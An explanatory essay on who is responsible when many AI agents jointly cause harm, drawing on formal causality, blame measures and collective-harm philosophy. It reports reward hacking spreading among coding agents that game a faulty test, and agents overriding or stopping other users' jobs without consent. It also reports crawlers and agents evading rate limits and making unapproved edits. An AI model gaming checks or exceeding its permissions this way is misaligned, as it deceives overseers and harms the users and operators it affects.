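# Who is responsible when AI agents cause harm together and none of them broke a rule

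## How can harm come from actions that were each acceptable?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending requests to a website, trading, or setting prices. The developer is the company that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the company or person that puts it to use. One firm can be both. When a single agent does damage, investigators usually look for the rule it broke, and then for the people who should have prevented the breach. When many agents act at once, investigators may find no broken rule, because each agent can stay within its rules while their combined actions cause an outage, a price rise or a pattern of discrimination. Such damage is a collective harm, and the actions behind it may all be innocuous, meaning that each breaks no rule and would do no harm without the others.

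Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, that interacting agents may cause harms that nobody could predict from the properties of each agent alone. They also point to the "problem of many hands", an old difficulty in the ethics of large organisations, where it becomes harder to say who is responsible for an outcome as more people contribute to it.

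Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" can mean causing a harm, deserving blame, or being liable, which means having a legal duty to pay. Whether someone caused a harm is a question of fact, but they deserve blame only if they knew of the danger, or had reason to know, and could have acted differently. Someone can often be responsible in one of these senses but not the others. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but deserves no blame. Racing through a red light at an empty junction is blameworthy even though nobody is harmed. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless mistake without having done anything wrong. AI agents can clearly cause things, but philosophers disagree about whether software can deserve blame. An agent owns nothing that a court could order it to hand over, so a person or company has to be liable. That could be the developer, the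 deployer, the owner of the system that failed, or whoever wrote the rules.

People also have different reasons for asking who is responsible. Compensation returns money to the victim who lost it. Deterrence penalizes carelessness so that the next deployer takes more care. Repair gets the system working again, and the person best placed to do it may have done nothing wrong. Learning helps protect other systems that might fail the same way. An answer that serves one purpose can be useless for another. A rough idea of how the accident happened can be enough for an insurer to settle a claim, but not for an engineer to fix the system. An engineer who expects a lawsuit may also keep quiet about what the logs contain.

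### The four-agent example

In a fictional example, four agents, A, B, C and D, use the same booking server. A and B each send 40 requests a second, and C and D each send 30. All four are within the limit of 40 requests a second per agent, but the server fails when the total goes above 100. The total is 140, so the server goes down, and the outage costs $120,000.

A cap of 40 requests a second per agent protects the server only while no more than two agents use it fully. Two agents at that rate send 80 requests a second, which the server can handle, but three send 120 and overload it. A cap of 25 would have been safe for four agents, but it would also slow down two agents that had the server to themselves, and a fifth agent would make it unsafe again. Whoever sets a per-agent limit can guarantee a maximum total only by also controlling the number of agents.

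### Four ways of combining badly

In the four-agent example, nobody loses anything until the agents' combined requests exceed 100 a second. Above that threshold the whole $120,000 is lost at once, whether the total is 101 or 140. With street noise, by contrast, each extra source makes things a little worse, so one can at least imagine measuring its share. The $120,000 is harder to divide because the same contribution may matter completely or not at all, depending on what the other agents do.

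Agents can also cause harm by reacting to the same signal. Suppose the server merely slows down, and all four agents have the standard instruction to resend any request that gets no answer. This is sound engineering for one agent, but four agents resending together add load to a server that is already slow. They exchange no messages, and their logs would show no coordination. Market prices are also signals, and pricing programs that follow them can push prices up without any agreement between the sellers.

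Whether acceptable actions cause harm can depend on timing alone. If A and B send their 80 requests in one second, and C and D send their 60 in the next, the server handles all 140, but it would fail if they all arrived in the same second. An October 2025 outage at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services began when automated processes did ordinary jobs in an unlucky order.

The information needed to predict the outage may also be split among several parties. The server's operator may know that it fails above 100, and each deployer knows its own agent's rate. Anyone with all five numbers could see the outage coming, but perhaps no one has them. This matters more for blame than for causation, since blame usually depends on what a person could have known.

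### Local checks that all pass

The natural response is to check each agent more carefully. Two papers from 2026 contain short proofs that this need not help.

The proof about lending comes from the AI lab of the bank Santander, where de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, imagine two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has thin files, that is, sparse credit records, so any estimate of their creditworthiness is less certain. Each scoring agent plays safe by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

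score = estimate − λ × s + noise

The term s is the uncertainty for the applicant's group, which is larger for thin files, and λ is a positive number that sets how cautious the agent is. The noise averages zero. An agent approves every applicant whose score reaches its threshold. The local check requires that two applicants with the same score in the same context get the same decision. Every agent always passes this check because it decides only by comparing a score with a threshold.

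The researchers' simulation uses uncertainties of 0.30 for applicants with full files and 0.65 for those with thin files. With λ at 0.3 and no noise, two applicants who both have an estimate of 0.5 would score 0.41 with a full file and 0.305 with a thin one. If the threshold is 0.35, the agent approves the first and refuses the second. It still gives the same answer to any two people with the same score. Across the whole population, though, thin-file scores shift downward and the two groups' approval rates diverge. A bank that has promised to keep that difference below some bound can therefore break its promise while passing every local check.

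The researchers call this result deliberately modest. It may be more modest than it looks, since the proof requires no interaction between agents, and a single agent with the same penalty would produce the same gap. The result shows that a consistency check cannot replace a limit on unequal outcomes. Agents interact only in the researchers' simulation, where 200 scoring agents adjust their caution in response to a shared signal about losses on the bank's loans. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points, and the local check never records a violation. Caution tends to rise by design, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but does not estimate what happens in real banks.

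More useful, perhaps, is the way de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues sort such failures into six types, because the types call for different controls:

- Outcome: each part has some property, such as fairness or a safe volume of traffic, and the whole lacks it.
- Interaction: agents respond to one another strategically, and the incentives change, as in collusion.
- Shared environment: agents do not coordinate but react to the same signals, which leads to concentration or exclusion.
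- Information: shared memory, messages or other shared data carry effects from one agent to another.
- Control: each permission is valid, but a chain of them amounts to an action that nobody authorised.
- Accountability: no component and no owner can explain or answer for the joint outcome.

The four-agent example is an outcome failure. Accountability is a slightly odd fit for the list because it describes what people find after a harm and can accompany any of the other types.

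*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose having two capabilities, u1 and u2, is enough to reach a forbidden one, f, and there is no other way to reach it. For example, u1 might be reading customer records and u2 sending email to outsiders. An agent with only u1 cannot reach f, and neither can an agent with only u2, but together they have both capabilities and can reach it. Testing each agent separately will not reveal this danger, however good the tests are.

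This failure can arise only where a capability depends on two or more others together. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have long known the pattern, and presents the contribution as a precise statement of it for AI agents that use tools. Of 900 recorded runs in which agents used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most of these joint dependencies may be harmless, so the figure does not measure how often danger arises.

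Spera also derives a test for groups. It pools everything the agents can do and looks for a minimal unsafe set, which reaches something forbidden but would not if it lost any one of its members. If each agent's traffic counts as a capability, the four-agent example contains two of these sets. A, B and C together send 110 requests a second, and so do A, B and D. The test's reliability depends on its list of forbidden combinations, which somebody has to draw up with the whole group in mind. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same conclusion about groups from the theory of what computers can and cannot decide.

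### Crawlers on public websites

Proofs of this kind show what is possible, and the experience of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, gives an idea of what happens in practice. Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, now visit its sites in great numbers, many of them to collect material for AI systems. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes a sharp rise in demand since the beginning of 2024, especially for the foundation's 144 million images, videos and other files.

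*Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides by Petrillo and Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation for a 2025 internet engineering meeting, reports that bandwidth had grown 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots make up 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. This is because caching centres keep copies of popular articles, which are mostly what human readers want. Crawlers visit everything, including pages that few people read, so more of their requests reach the main data centres.

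After former US president Jimmy Carter died, many people watched a 90-minute video of his debate with Ronald Reagan, and for about an hour some readers found Wikipedia pages slow to load. The Wikimedia Foundation's network normally absorbs such spikes, and the foundation blamed the crawlers, according to *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*, a report on the German technology news site heise. But the viewers also added to the load, and nobody would blame them for it. The operator of one well-behaved crawler could make much the same defence, that it added to the load but did nothing wrong.

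In a more recent and less clear-cut case, the foundation said in October 2026 that agents operated by OpenAI had made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that this activity may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the query service for Wikidata, the free database of facts behind Wikipedia. Half of outside queries timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

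Both stories involve rule-breaking. Greig also describes edits to Wikipedia without the approval that bots need, and attempts to misuse a note-taking tool. Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers fetch pages that the site has put off limits, or get around its rate limits. Wikimedia's published figures for total load do not separate these crawlers from compliant ones, so they cannot be read as the harm done by compliant crawlers. Petrillo and Müller also mention a cause that breaks no rule. Several teams in a big company may fetch the same data, and the company does not always have an overview of its own traffic. In that case, at least, one deployer can answer for all the teams.

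Wikimedia has signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons*, an article in Internet Policy Review, notes that one can read these deals narrowly as cost recovery. Charging by use has a practical advantage when harm is collective, because nobody needs to establish whose requests slowed the site.

### Teams in which every user has an agent

Experiments give clearer evidence because researchers can keep the task fixed and change only who acts for whom. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) does this in 77 scenarios where several people share something scarce. In the first arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, acts for everyone. In the second, each person has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. In the third, the separate agents cannot message one another. The scenarios cover a research group's budget for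 AI computing, urgent appointments at a full clinic, joint orders and bookings, and programmers' fixes that must go in before a software release. Current models can handle each request on its own, so a poor group result suggests a failure of coordination.

Some of the largest gaps between teams and a coordinator arose over the shared budget. In one scenario, four users had jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units in which language models process text) but shared a budget of 100 million. Over 25 scenarios of this kind, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for a coordinator running the same model. Claude Sonnet 5 teams achieved 12%, against 32% for their coordinator. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams achieved 7% and the Sonnet 5 teams 2%. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from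 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Whether the agents behaved acceptably depends on the model. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. The AI judge that assessed consent found that Opus 5 agents never did so, but the researchers had not validated the judge against human judgments. The Opus 5 result is therefore the closest match to harm without a rule-breaker. As a group, the Opus 5 agents still achieved less than half of what a coordinator delivered.

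In the joint orders, requests often reached the agent placing the order too late. One user would make a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the message had entered that agent's working context in time in only 47 to 67%. The result followed the request in 56 to 68% of runs where the message had arrived in time, and in only 19 to 36% where it had not. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases on a platform that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 runs kept the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% when rerun without the block; for Sonnet 5 the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference. The platform's owner was therefore better placed than any of the deployers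 to fix the problem.

Divided knowledge only partly explains why teams of agents fail. When facts about a clinic patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the patient who lost a place in 70.2% of cases, while the coordinator did so in 84.6%. For 80% of the patients the teams failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but none acted on them. The share was 47% for Sonnet 5, so missing information probably mattered more there.

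These losses were simulated and measured against an ideal result or a coordinator, unlike a real bystander's $120,000 bill. The agents' conduct in the joint orders was also not blameless. At least one agent overrode another user's request in 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their team runs.

### When agents do break a rule

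In some group failures, it is clear which agents did wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written to get past the faulty test, but an agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. In these networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

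Looking for a rule-breaker works well in this case. Every agent had the rule in its instructions, and the record contains every cheat, so an investigator could name each offender. It was also possible to follow the rule, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A list of offenders would still be an incomplete explanation. In a separate experiment, Vaid used one sentence to tell agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no teammate's cheat to copy, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this. A deployer could write the same sentence in good faith to describe how the system works, without breaking any rule.

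## Did any single agent make a difference?

When nobody broke a rule, an investigator can still apply the but-for test, which courts also use. Under this test, an action is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the four-agent example, the agents send a total of 140 requests a second to a server that can handle at most 100. Removing either A or B, which send 40 each, brings the total down to 100, so each is a cause of the outage. Removing either C or D, which send 30 each, leaves 110 and the server still fails, so neither is a cause.

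C and D together send 60 requests a second, and if neither had sent any, the total would have been a safe 80. Each avoids blame only because the other was also sending requests.

Small changes in the server's capacity, which no deployer controls, also change how many agents count as causes, even if the agents do exactly the same things. Two agents pass the test when the server fails above 100. If it failed above 99, none would pass, because any three agents would still overload it. If it failed only above 110, all four would pass.

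The answer also depends on what "without" means. To save the server, A would have had to send nothing. If A had slowed to 25 requests a second, the cap that would have been safe for four agents, the total would still have been 125. Someone will therefore call A a cause if they compare its conduct with sending nothing, but not if they compare it with sending at a more considerate rate.

The problem is redundancy, where a harm has more causes than it needs. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates this with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Neither throw passes the but-for test, yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle.

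### Changing other facts and asking again

The best-known repair comes from the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*. They keep the but-for question but let the investigator ask it in a slightly different situation, where some other facts have changed. For C, it works like this:

1. Check that both things really happened. C sent its requests, and the server failed.
2. Change some other fact. Suppose that D had sent nothing, so that the total is 110.
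3. Now take C away as well. The total drops to 80 and the server survives, so in this situation C is decisive.
4. Put C back and check that the server fails whether or not D is silent. It does, at 110 or at 140.

C is therefore a cause after all, and so is D by the same reasoning. The last step rules out any change that would prevent the harm by itself. For example, the investigator cannot suppose that A was silent, because the total would then be 100 and the server would survive even with C running.

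The same step clears Billy, provided the investigator records whose rock hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's throw would seem decisive. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if the investigator holds that fact fixed, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. The same issue arises with server logs. Suppose the requests from A, B and C brought the server down, and D's arrived just afterwards. An investigator whose model includes the order of arrival would clear D, while one who looked only at the total would not. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give opposite answers, and they think people should then argue about which model describes the world better. That is reasonable, but it gives a good deal of influence to whoever builds the model.

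Changing other facts can also produce too many causes. Halpern discusses an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The two votes for the loser are not causes of the win, as one would hope. But if there is also a third candidate, who gets no votes, an investigator may suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate instead, making the count 9, 2 and 8. If one of the loser's two supporters had also switched to the third candidate, the winner would have been tied at 9. That supporter's vote for the loser therefore counts as a cause of the winner's victory, only because a third candidate was on the ballot.

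Halpern's 2015 version prevents this by letting the investigator hold other facts as they really were, but not change them. Under this stricter rule, A and B are still causes, but C alone is not, because the investigator can't suppose that D was silent. C and D together are a cause, because removing both would have saved the server, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. This fits the example rather well, because it separates the agents that could have prevented the outage alone from those that could have done so only as a pair. But Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version and lists rival definitions published as recently as 2025.

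A simpler test counts all four agents as causes. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the harm. In the example, the smallest sufficient sets are the two that Spera's test picks out: A, B and C, and A, B and D. Every agent belongs to at least one of them. Porter and colleagues set a low bar on purpose, because they treat causing a harm as necessary for moral or legal responsibility but not sufficient. The investigator still needs a way to distinguish between the agents, since the test includes every agent on the server.

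### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They count how many other things would have to change before an action became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, the degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

and anything that is not a cause at all scores 0. Their main example is a vote among 11 people. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six was decisive already and scores 1.

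In the four-agent example, A and B are each decisive without any changes, so k is 0 and each scores 1. C becomes decisive if D is silent, and vice versa. That one change is enough, so k is 1 for both C and D, and each scores 1/2.

These numbers measure how close each agent came to deciding the outcome alone. Stopping A or B would have been enough to save the server, whereas stopping C would have helped only if D had stopped too. The numbers are not shares of the harm, since they add up to 3, and a court that multiplied each by the $120,000 loss would collect $360,000. They also don't track traffic, since A sends a third more than C but scores twice as much. The score is useful to engineers, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check how well a system tolerates faults. If no component has a high degree of responsibility for a system's working, no single breakdown will stop it.

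The score is an awkward guide to blame because it shrinks as the number of agents grows. If 100 agents on the same server each send 30 requests a second, any four are enough to overload it. For one agent to become decisive, 96 others would have to stop sending requests, so each agent scores 1/97. The overload is far worse than in the original example, yet every deployer could point to a score of about 1%.

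The score is also hard to compute in large systems. Chockler and Halpern show that computing it is, in general, at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which no known method stays fast as the number of variables grows.

### What the deployers knew

The analysis so far has not depended on what the deployers knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the average of a person's degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because as far as each knew, he had a one-in-ten chance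 of firing the fatal shot.

In the four-agent example, the relevant beliefs are presumably the deployers'. Suppose they all know one another's request rates but not the server's limit. They think there is a 50% chance that the server fails above 100 and a 50% chance that it can handle 200. In the second case there is no outage to be responsible for. The degree of blame is therefore half of 1/2, or 1/4, for C's deployer and half of 1, or 1/2, for A's deployer.

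If the server's operator had published the limit, a deployer would have little excuse for not knowing it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero if it is judged by what the doctor believed. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the blame is high if it is judged by what the doctor would then have believed. By the same reasoning, publishing the limit would double the degree of blame to 1/2 for C's deployer and 1 for A's. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so somebody still has to decide how much a deployer ought to find out.

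A person may also know about a danger but be able to avoid it only at great cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add this to the calculation. They compare what someone did with each alternative that was open to them:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the harm was with the action than with the alternative, or zero if it was no more likely. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than the action, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. When N is large, the extra cost does little to excuse the person. The person's final score is the highest result across all the alternatives.

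Suppose that every deployer knew all the rates and the server's limit, that pausing A would have cost its deployer $20,000, and that N is $100,000. Pausing A would have prevented an otherwise certain outage, so δ is 1 and the blameworthiness of A's deployer is 0.8. The outage was certain with or without C, so for C's deployer both δ and blameworthiness are 0, even if pausing C would have cost nothing. On the same facts, Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for C's deployer is 1/2.

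Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem in a case about overfishing. If each fisherman rightly expects the others to overfish, each can truthfully say that holding back would not have saved the fish. Each fisherman then gets very little blame for what they all did together, a result the two researchers call "somewhat disconcerting".

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, respond by assessing the group first. In their version, 100 fishermen share a lake where the fish will die out if 10 or more of the fishermen overfish. The group's blameworthiness depends on how much the fishermen could have reduced the danger by coordinating, and how hard that would have been. If they could easily have agreed on fines or installed sensors to monitor catches, the group is very blameworthy. If no two of them spoke the same language, it is hardly blameworthy.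 By the same reasoning, C and D's deployers could have prevented the outage together, so their joint blameworthiness is close to 1 if a short message would have been enough to coordinate, and close to 0 if neither had any way of finding the other.

Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, which averages how much each member adds to the group's blame over every order in which the members could have joined. In their example, a seven-member committee needs four yes votes to pass a bill, but five members vote no and it fails. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, that members could raise everyone's chances by putting pressure on one another, and that changing her vote would cost her 2,000 units. The committee's blameworthiness is about 0.390, and hers is about 0.073. If changing her vote would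 cost only 500 units, her blameworthiness rises to 0.120.

If she believed that pressure was less effective, the committee's figure would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise slightly to 0.079 because her own vote would matter more. A member with the original beliefs who voted yes would still get 0.022, because she could have pressed the others to vote yes too. Similarly, a deployer that behaved perfectly on a shared server might deserve a little blame for never raising the alarm.

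These figures look a little more precise than they are, because they depend on how someone chooses N, estimates the costs and decides whose beliefs to use. Some philosophers also doubt that group blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern mention Cooper, who in 1968 compared group blame to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not in fixed amounts from each. Friedenberg and Halpern intend their definition partly as a description of how people judge blame, and they planned experiments to test whether people blame a group less when its members would have found it hard to coordinate.

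### Acts that seem to make no difference

C's deployer can say in its defence that the server would have gone down anyway. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is a good excuse. The classic case is Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, from 1984. In the version in Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current so slightly that the victim cannot feel the change, but the victim is in agony when all thousand are on. Each torturer can say that their one switch made no difference. Gunnemyr's *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021) calls this the inefficacy argument: if an act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives you no reason to avoid the act.

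Kagan rejects dividing the harm equally, which would assign $30,000 to each of the four agents, as creative bookkeeping. Being in a group that causes harm does not show that one's own act caused any. Counting equal shares can also lead to bad choices. Suppose four people are enough to save 25 lives, and a fifth can either join them or save one other person who will otherwise die. If the fifth joins, each rescuer gets credit for five lives, which would seem to justify joining.

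Kagan himself answers by considering the chance of making a difference. If a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold, most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering another order. On average, each purchase causes one more chicken to suffer, just as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

The booking server also has a threshold, so the argument should apply to it. Suppose C's deployer knows that the server fails above 100 requests and treats every total from 1 to 120 for the other three agents as equally likely. C's 30 requests change the outcome if the others send between 71 and 100, which is 30 of the 120 possibilities. The expected damage from C's requests is therefore a quarter of $120,000, or $30,000. For A, which sends 40, the range is 61 to 100 and the expected damage is $40,000. Unless the requests are worth more than that,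 the deployers should hold them back.

This argument works only while the deployer doesn't know what the others are sending. If C's deployer learns that they are sending 110, C's chance of making a difference drops to zero. Kagan accepts this consequence. A shopper who knows for certain that 66 other chickens will be sold that day does no harm by buying the 67th, since the butcher will order two crates either way. By the same reasoning, a well-informed C has a complete excuse. So a deployer that sees the others' traffic could be in a better moral position than one that doesn't, even though it has more of the information needed to foresee the outage.

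Kagan also has to account for the torturers, since no single switch seems to have any chance of hurting the victim. He argues that such cases are impossible. If the victim were asked "Are you in pain?" after each switch, the reply would be no with no switches on and yes with all thousand on. The reply must change somewhere, so at least one switch makes a difference that the victim can notice. If he is right, the torturers are in the same position as the shoppers.

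Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, argues that Kagan's calculation may not hold. The response need not match the threshold, since a company that sells 1,000 fewer chickens than expected may look for new buyers instead of raising 1,000 fewer. The possible totals are also not equally likely. Nefsky draws on the philosopher Mark Budolfson, who points out that big producers plan for ordinary ups and downs in sales. The American company Tyson produced about 40.9 million chickens a week in 2013. If it would cut production only after sales fell by 5%, the monthly shortfall would have to reach about 8 million birds, and the chance that one purchase would determine whether it made the cut is almost zero.

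Both objections carry over to the server. The loss is $120,000 whatever the threshold is, so nothing guarantees that the expected damage will outweigh the benefit of sending the requests. The chance that C's traffic is decisive matters even more. If the operator keeps plenty of spare capacity, that chance might be 1 in 10,000, which makes the expected damage $12. But if the server usually runs close to its limit, the chance could be higher than the one in four calculated above. Traffic records could show how close to its limit the server runs, so the objection about the odds is a less serious problem for Kagan's method with a shared server than with a supermarket chicken.

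A harder problem remains even when everyone knows everything. *When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 essay on the philosophyetc.net site, argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm, there is no point in holding back alone, and the fault lies with the others. The essay is mainly about harms that arise even though everyone is acting correctly. C and D are an example, assuming that A and B keep sending. While D is sending, C makes no difference and may as well send too. But if D were silent, C's requests would bring the server down, so C ought to be silent. The same reasoning applies to D. C and D are therefore each doing the right thing, given what the other does, both when they both send and the server fails and when they both stay silent and it survives. Advice addressed to each deployer separately gives them no way to choose between these outcomes.

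One alternative is that taking part is enough. Wieland and van Oeveren propose that anyone who adds to the quantity that does the damage, such as the load on a server, participates in the harm and so has a reason to stop. Their proposal would cover C and D. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, objects that it also applies to groups that could exist but do not. A resident would then have a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because people would be crushed if the whole city walked down it at once. Nefsky also thinks the idea appeals to us only because we assume that each contribution does something, which is the point in dispute.

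Nefsky's own view is that an act can help without making a difference. In another of Parfit's cases, ten thousand people each have a pint of water to give to ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man no more than a drop, which he will not notice, but it still seems to help. In an interview-style post from 2016, *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky distinguishes contributions that make progress towards an outcome from those that are superfluous. If C paused, the total would fall from 140 to 110, which is three-quarters of the way back to 100. That looks like progress if there is a real chance that D will pause too. If D is certain to continue, C's pause achieves nothing, and C's deployer can again use that as an excuse.

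## When is no agent responsible, and can a system be designed so that one always is?

C's excuse depends on what D was going to do. Computer scientists who study groups of agents often ignore such predictions and ask what each agent could have guaranteed. Under this definition, called strategic responsibility, an agent is responsible for a harm if, at some point beforehand, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated, and criticised, the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Strategic responsibility is a strict reading of that principle.

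Suppose each of the four agents on the booking server may send from 0 to 40 requests a second. None could have guaranteed that the server would survive, because the other three could overload it by sending 40 each. So although A and B pass the but-for test, no agent is strategically responsible for the outage. A harm for which no single agent is responsible falls into a responsibility gap.

### Three factories on three lakes

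*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) uses an invented case to show that whether there is a responsibility gap can depend on who acts first and who controls what. Three factories must each dump a load of pollutant into a lake. Factory F1 can use the North or East lake, F2 can use the East or West lake, and F3 can use the North or West lake. If any lake receives two loads, its fish die.

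When the factories all choose at once, none of them can guarantee that the fish survive, so nobody is ever responsible. Whatever F1 does, F2 and F3 might both choose West, and F2 and F3 each face the same problem.

If the factories act in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, F3 can sometimes save the fish:

| F1 chooses | F2 chooses | What F3 can still do | Responsible if fish die |
|---|---|---|---|
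| North | East | Save the fish by choosing West | F3 |
| North | West | Nothing | Nobody |
| East | East | Nothing | Nobody |
| East | West | Save the fish by choosing North | F3 |

Six of the eight possible sequences kill fish, and nobody is responsible in four of those six. Putting F1 and F2 under one company still leaves nobody responsible in those four, because that company has to choose before F3 does. A company that runs F2 and F3 can prevent the deaths whatever F1 chooses, by picking East and West if F1 chose North, or West and North if F1 chose East. That company is therefore responsible whenever fish die.

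That company needs to see what F1 did. No pair of choices for F2 and F3 is safe against both of F1's options, so a company that had to choose without knowing F1's choice could not guarantee safety, and the responsibility gap would return. On the booking server, a merger would work even without that kind of information. A deployer that ran both C and D could prevent an outage by switching them off, because A and B could then send at most 80 requests a second. That deployer would therefore be responsible for any outage.

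Lowering the cap would also close the gap. If each agent could send at most 33 requests a second, any three could send at most 99, so each deployer could prevent an outage by sending nothing. Four agents at the cap would still bring the server down, but no deployer could claim that it had been unable to prevent the outage.

### Dictators and shared blame

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) proved that when agents make a yes-or-no decision and everyone can see what has happened so far, the process has no responsibility gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. They call a process an elected dictatorship if every route through it passes a point where some agent is a dictator, meaning that from there the agent can force whichever answer it chooses, yes or no. Different routes may have different dictators.

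In one example, a university dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member can force a result. The dean could have settled the matter either way at the start, and so is responsible for whatever the committee decides.

Half of the proof is short, because a dictator could have forced the opposite of whatever happened. The other half starts from the assumption that a process has no gaps but has a route with no dictator on it.

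1. Find the first point on the route where some agent, X, can force either outcome. There must be such a point, because somebody is responsible for how the route ends. Say that X can force a yes.
2. X is not a dictator, so X cannot force a no from there.
3. The process can then continue in such a way that X keeps the power to force a yes and never gains the power to force a no. It ends in a yes.
4. Nobody else can force a no along the way, because two agents cannot both have the power to force opposite outcomes at the same moment.
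5. With no gaps, somebody must be responsible for this yes, and so must have been able to force a no before X's turn. But nobody could force anything before that point, which is a contradiction.

The theorem is less worrying for safety than it may seem, because it requires someone to be responsible whether the outcome is yes or no, while an engineer usually cares only about the harmful outcome. Naumov and Tao describe the launch of an American nuclear missile, where the president gives the order and two officers must turn their keys together. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if it happens. Nobody can force a launch, so responsibility gaps arise only when the missile isn't launched. Similarly, a deployer running both C and D could prevent every outage but could not cause one alone, since its two agents can send at most 80 requests a second. Someone would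 therefore be responsible for every outage, without there being a dictator. The theorem also fails for decisions with three possible outcomes.

Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob has to pick without knowing which is which. One of the choices would have won, but it would be odd to blame him for losing. Naumov and Tao therefore add that a responsible agent must know which strategy to use. A process then has no gaps if every route has a dictator who knows how to force either outcome, though this condition is stricter than necessary. Every process without gaps has, on each route, someone who knows how to force one outcome and has the power, perhaps without knowing how, to force the other, but a process can meet this weaker condition and still have gaps. If Bob can also lose by withdrawing, he knows how to lose and has a winning choice that he cannot identify, but nobody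 is responsible when he loses.

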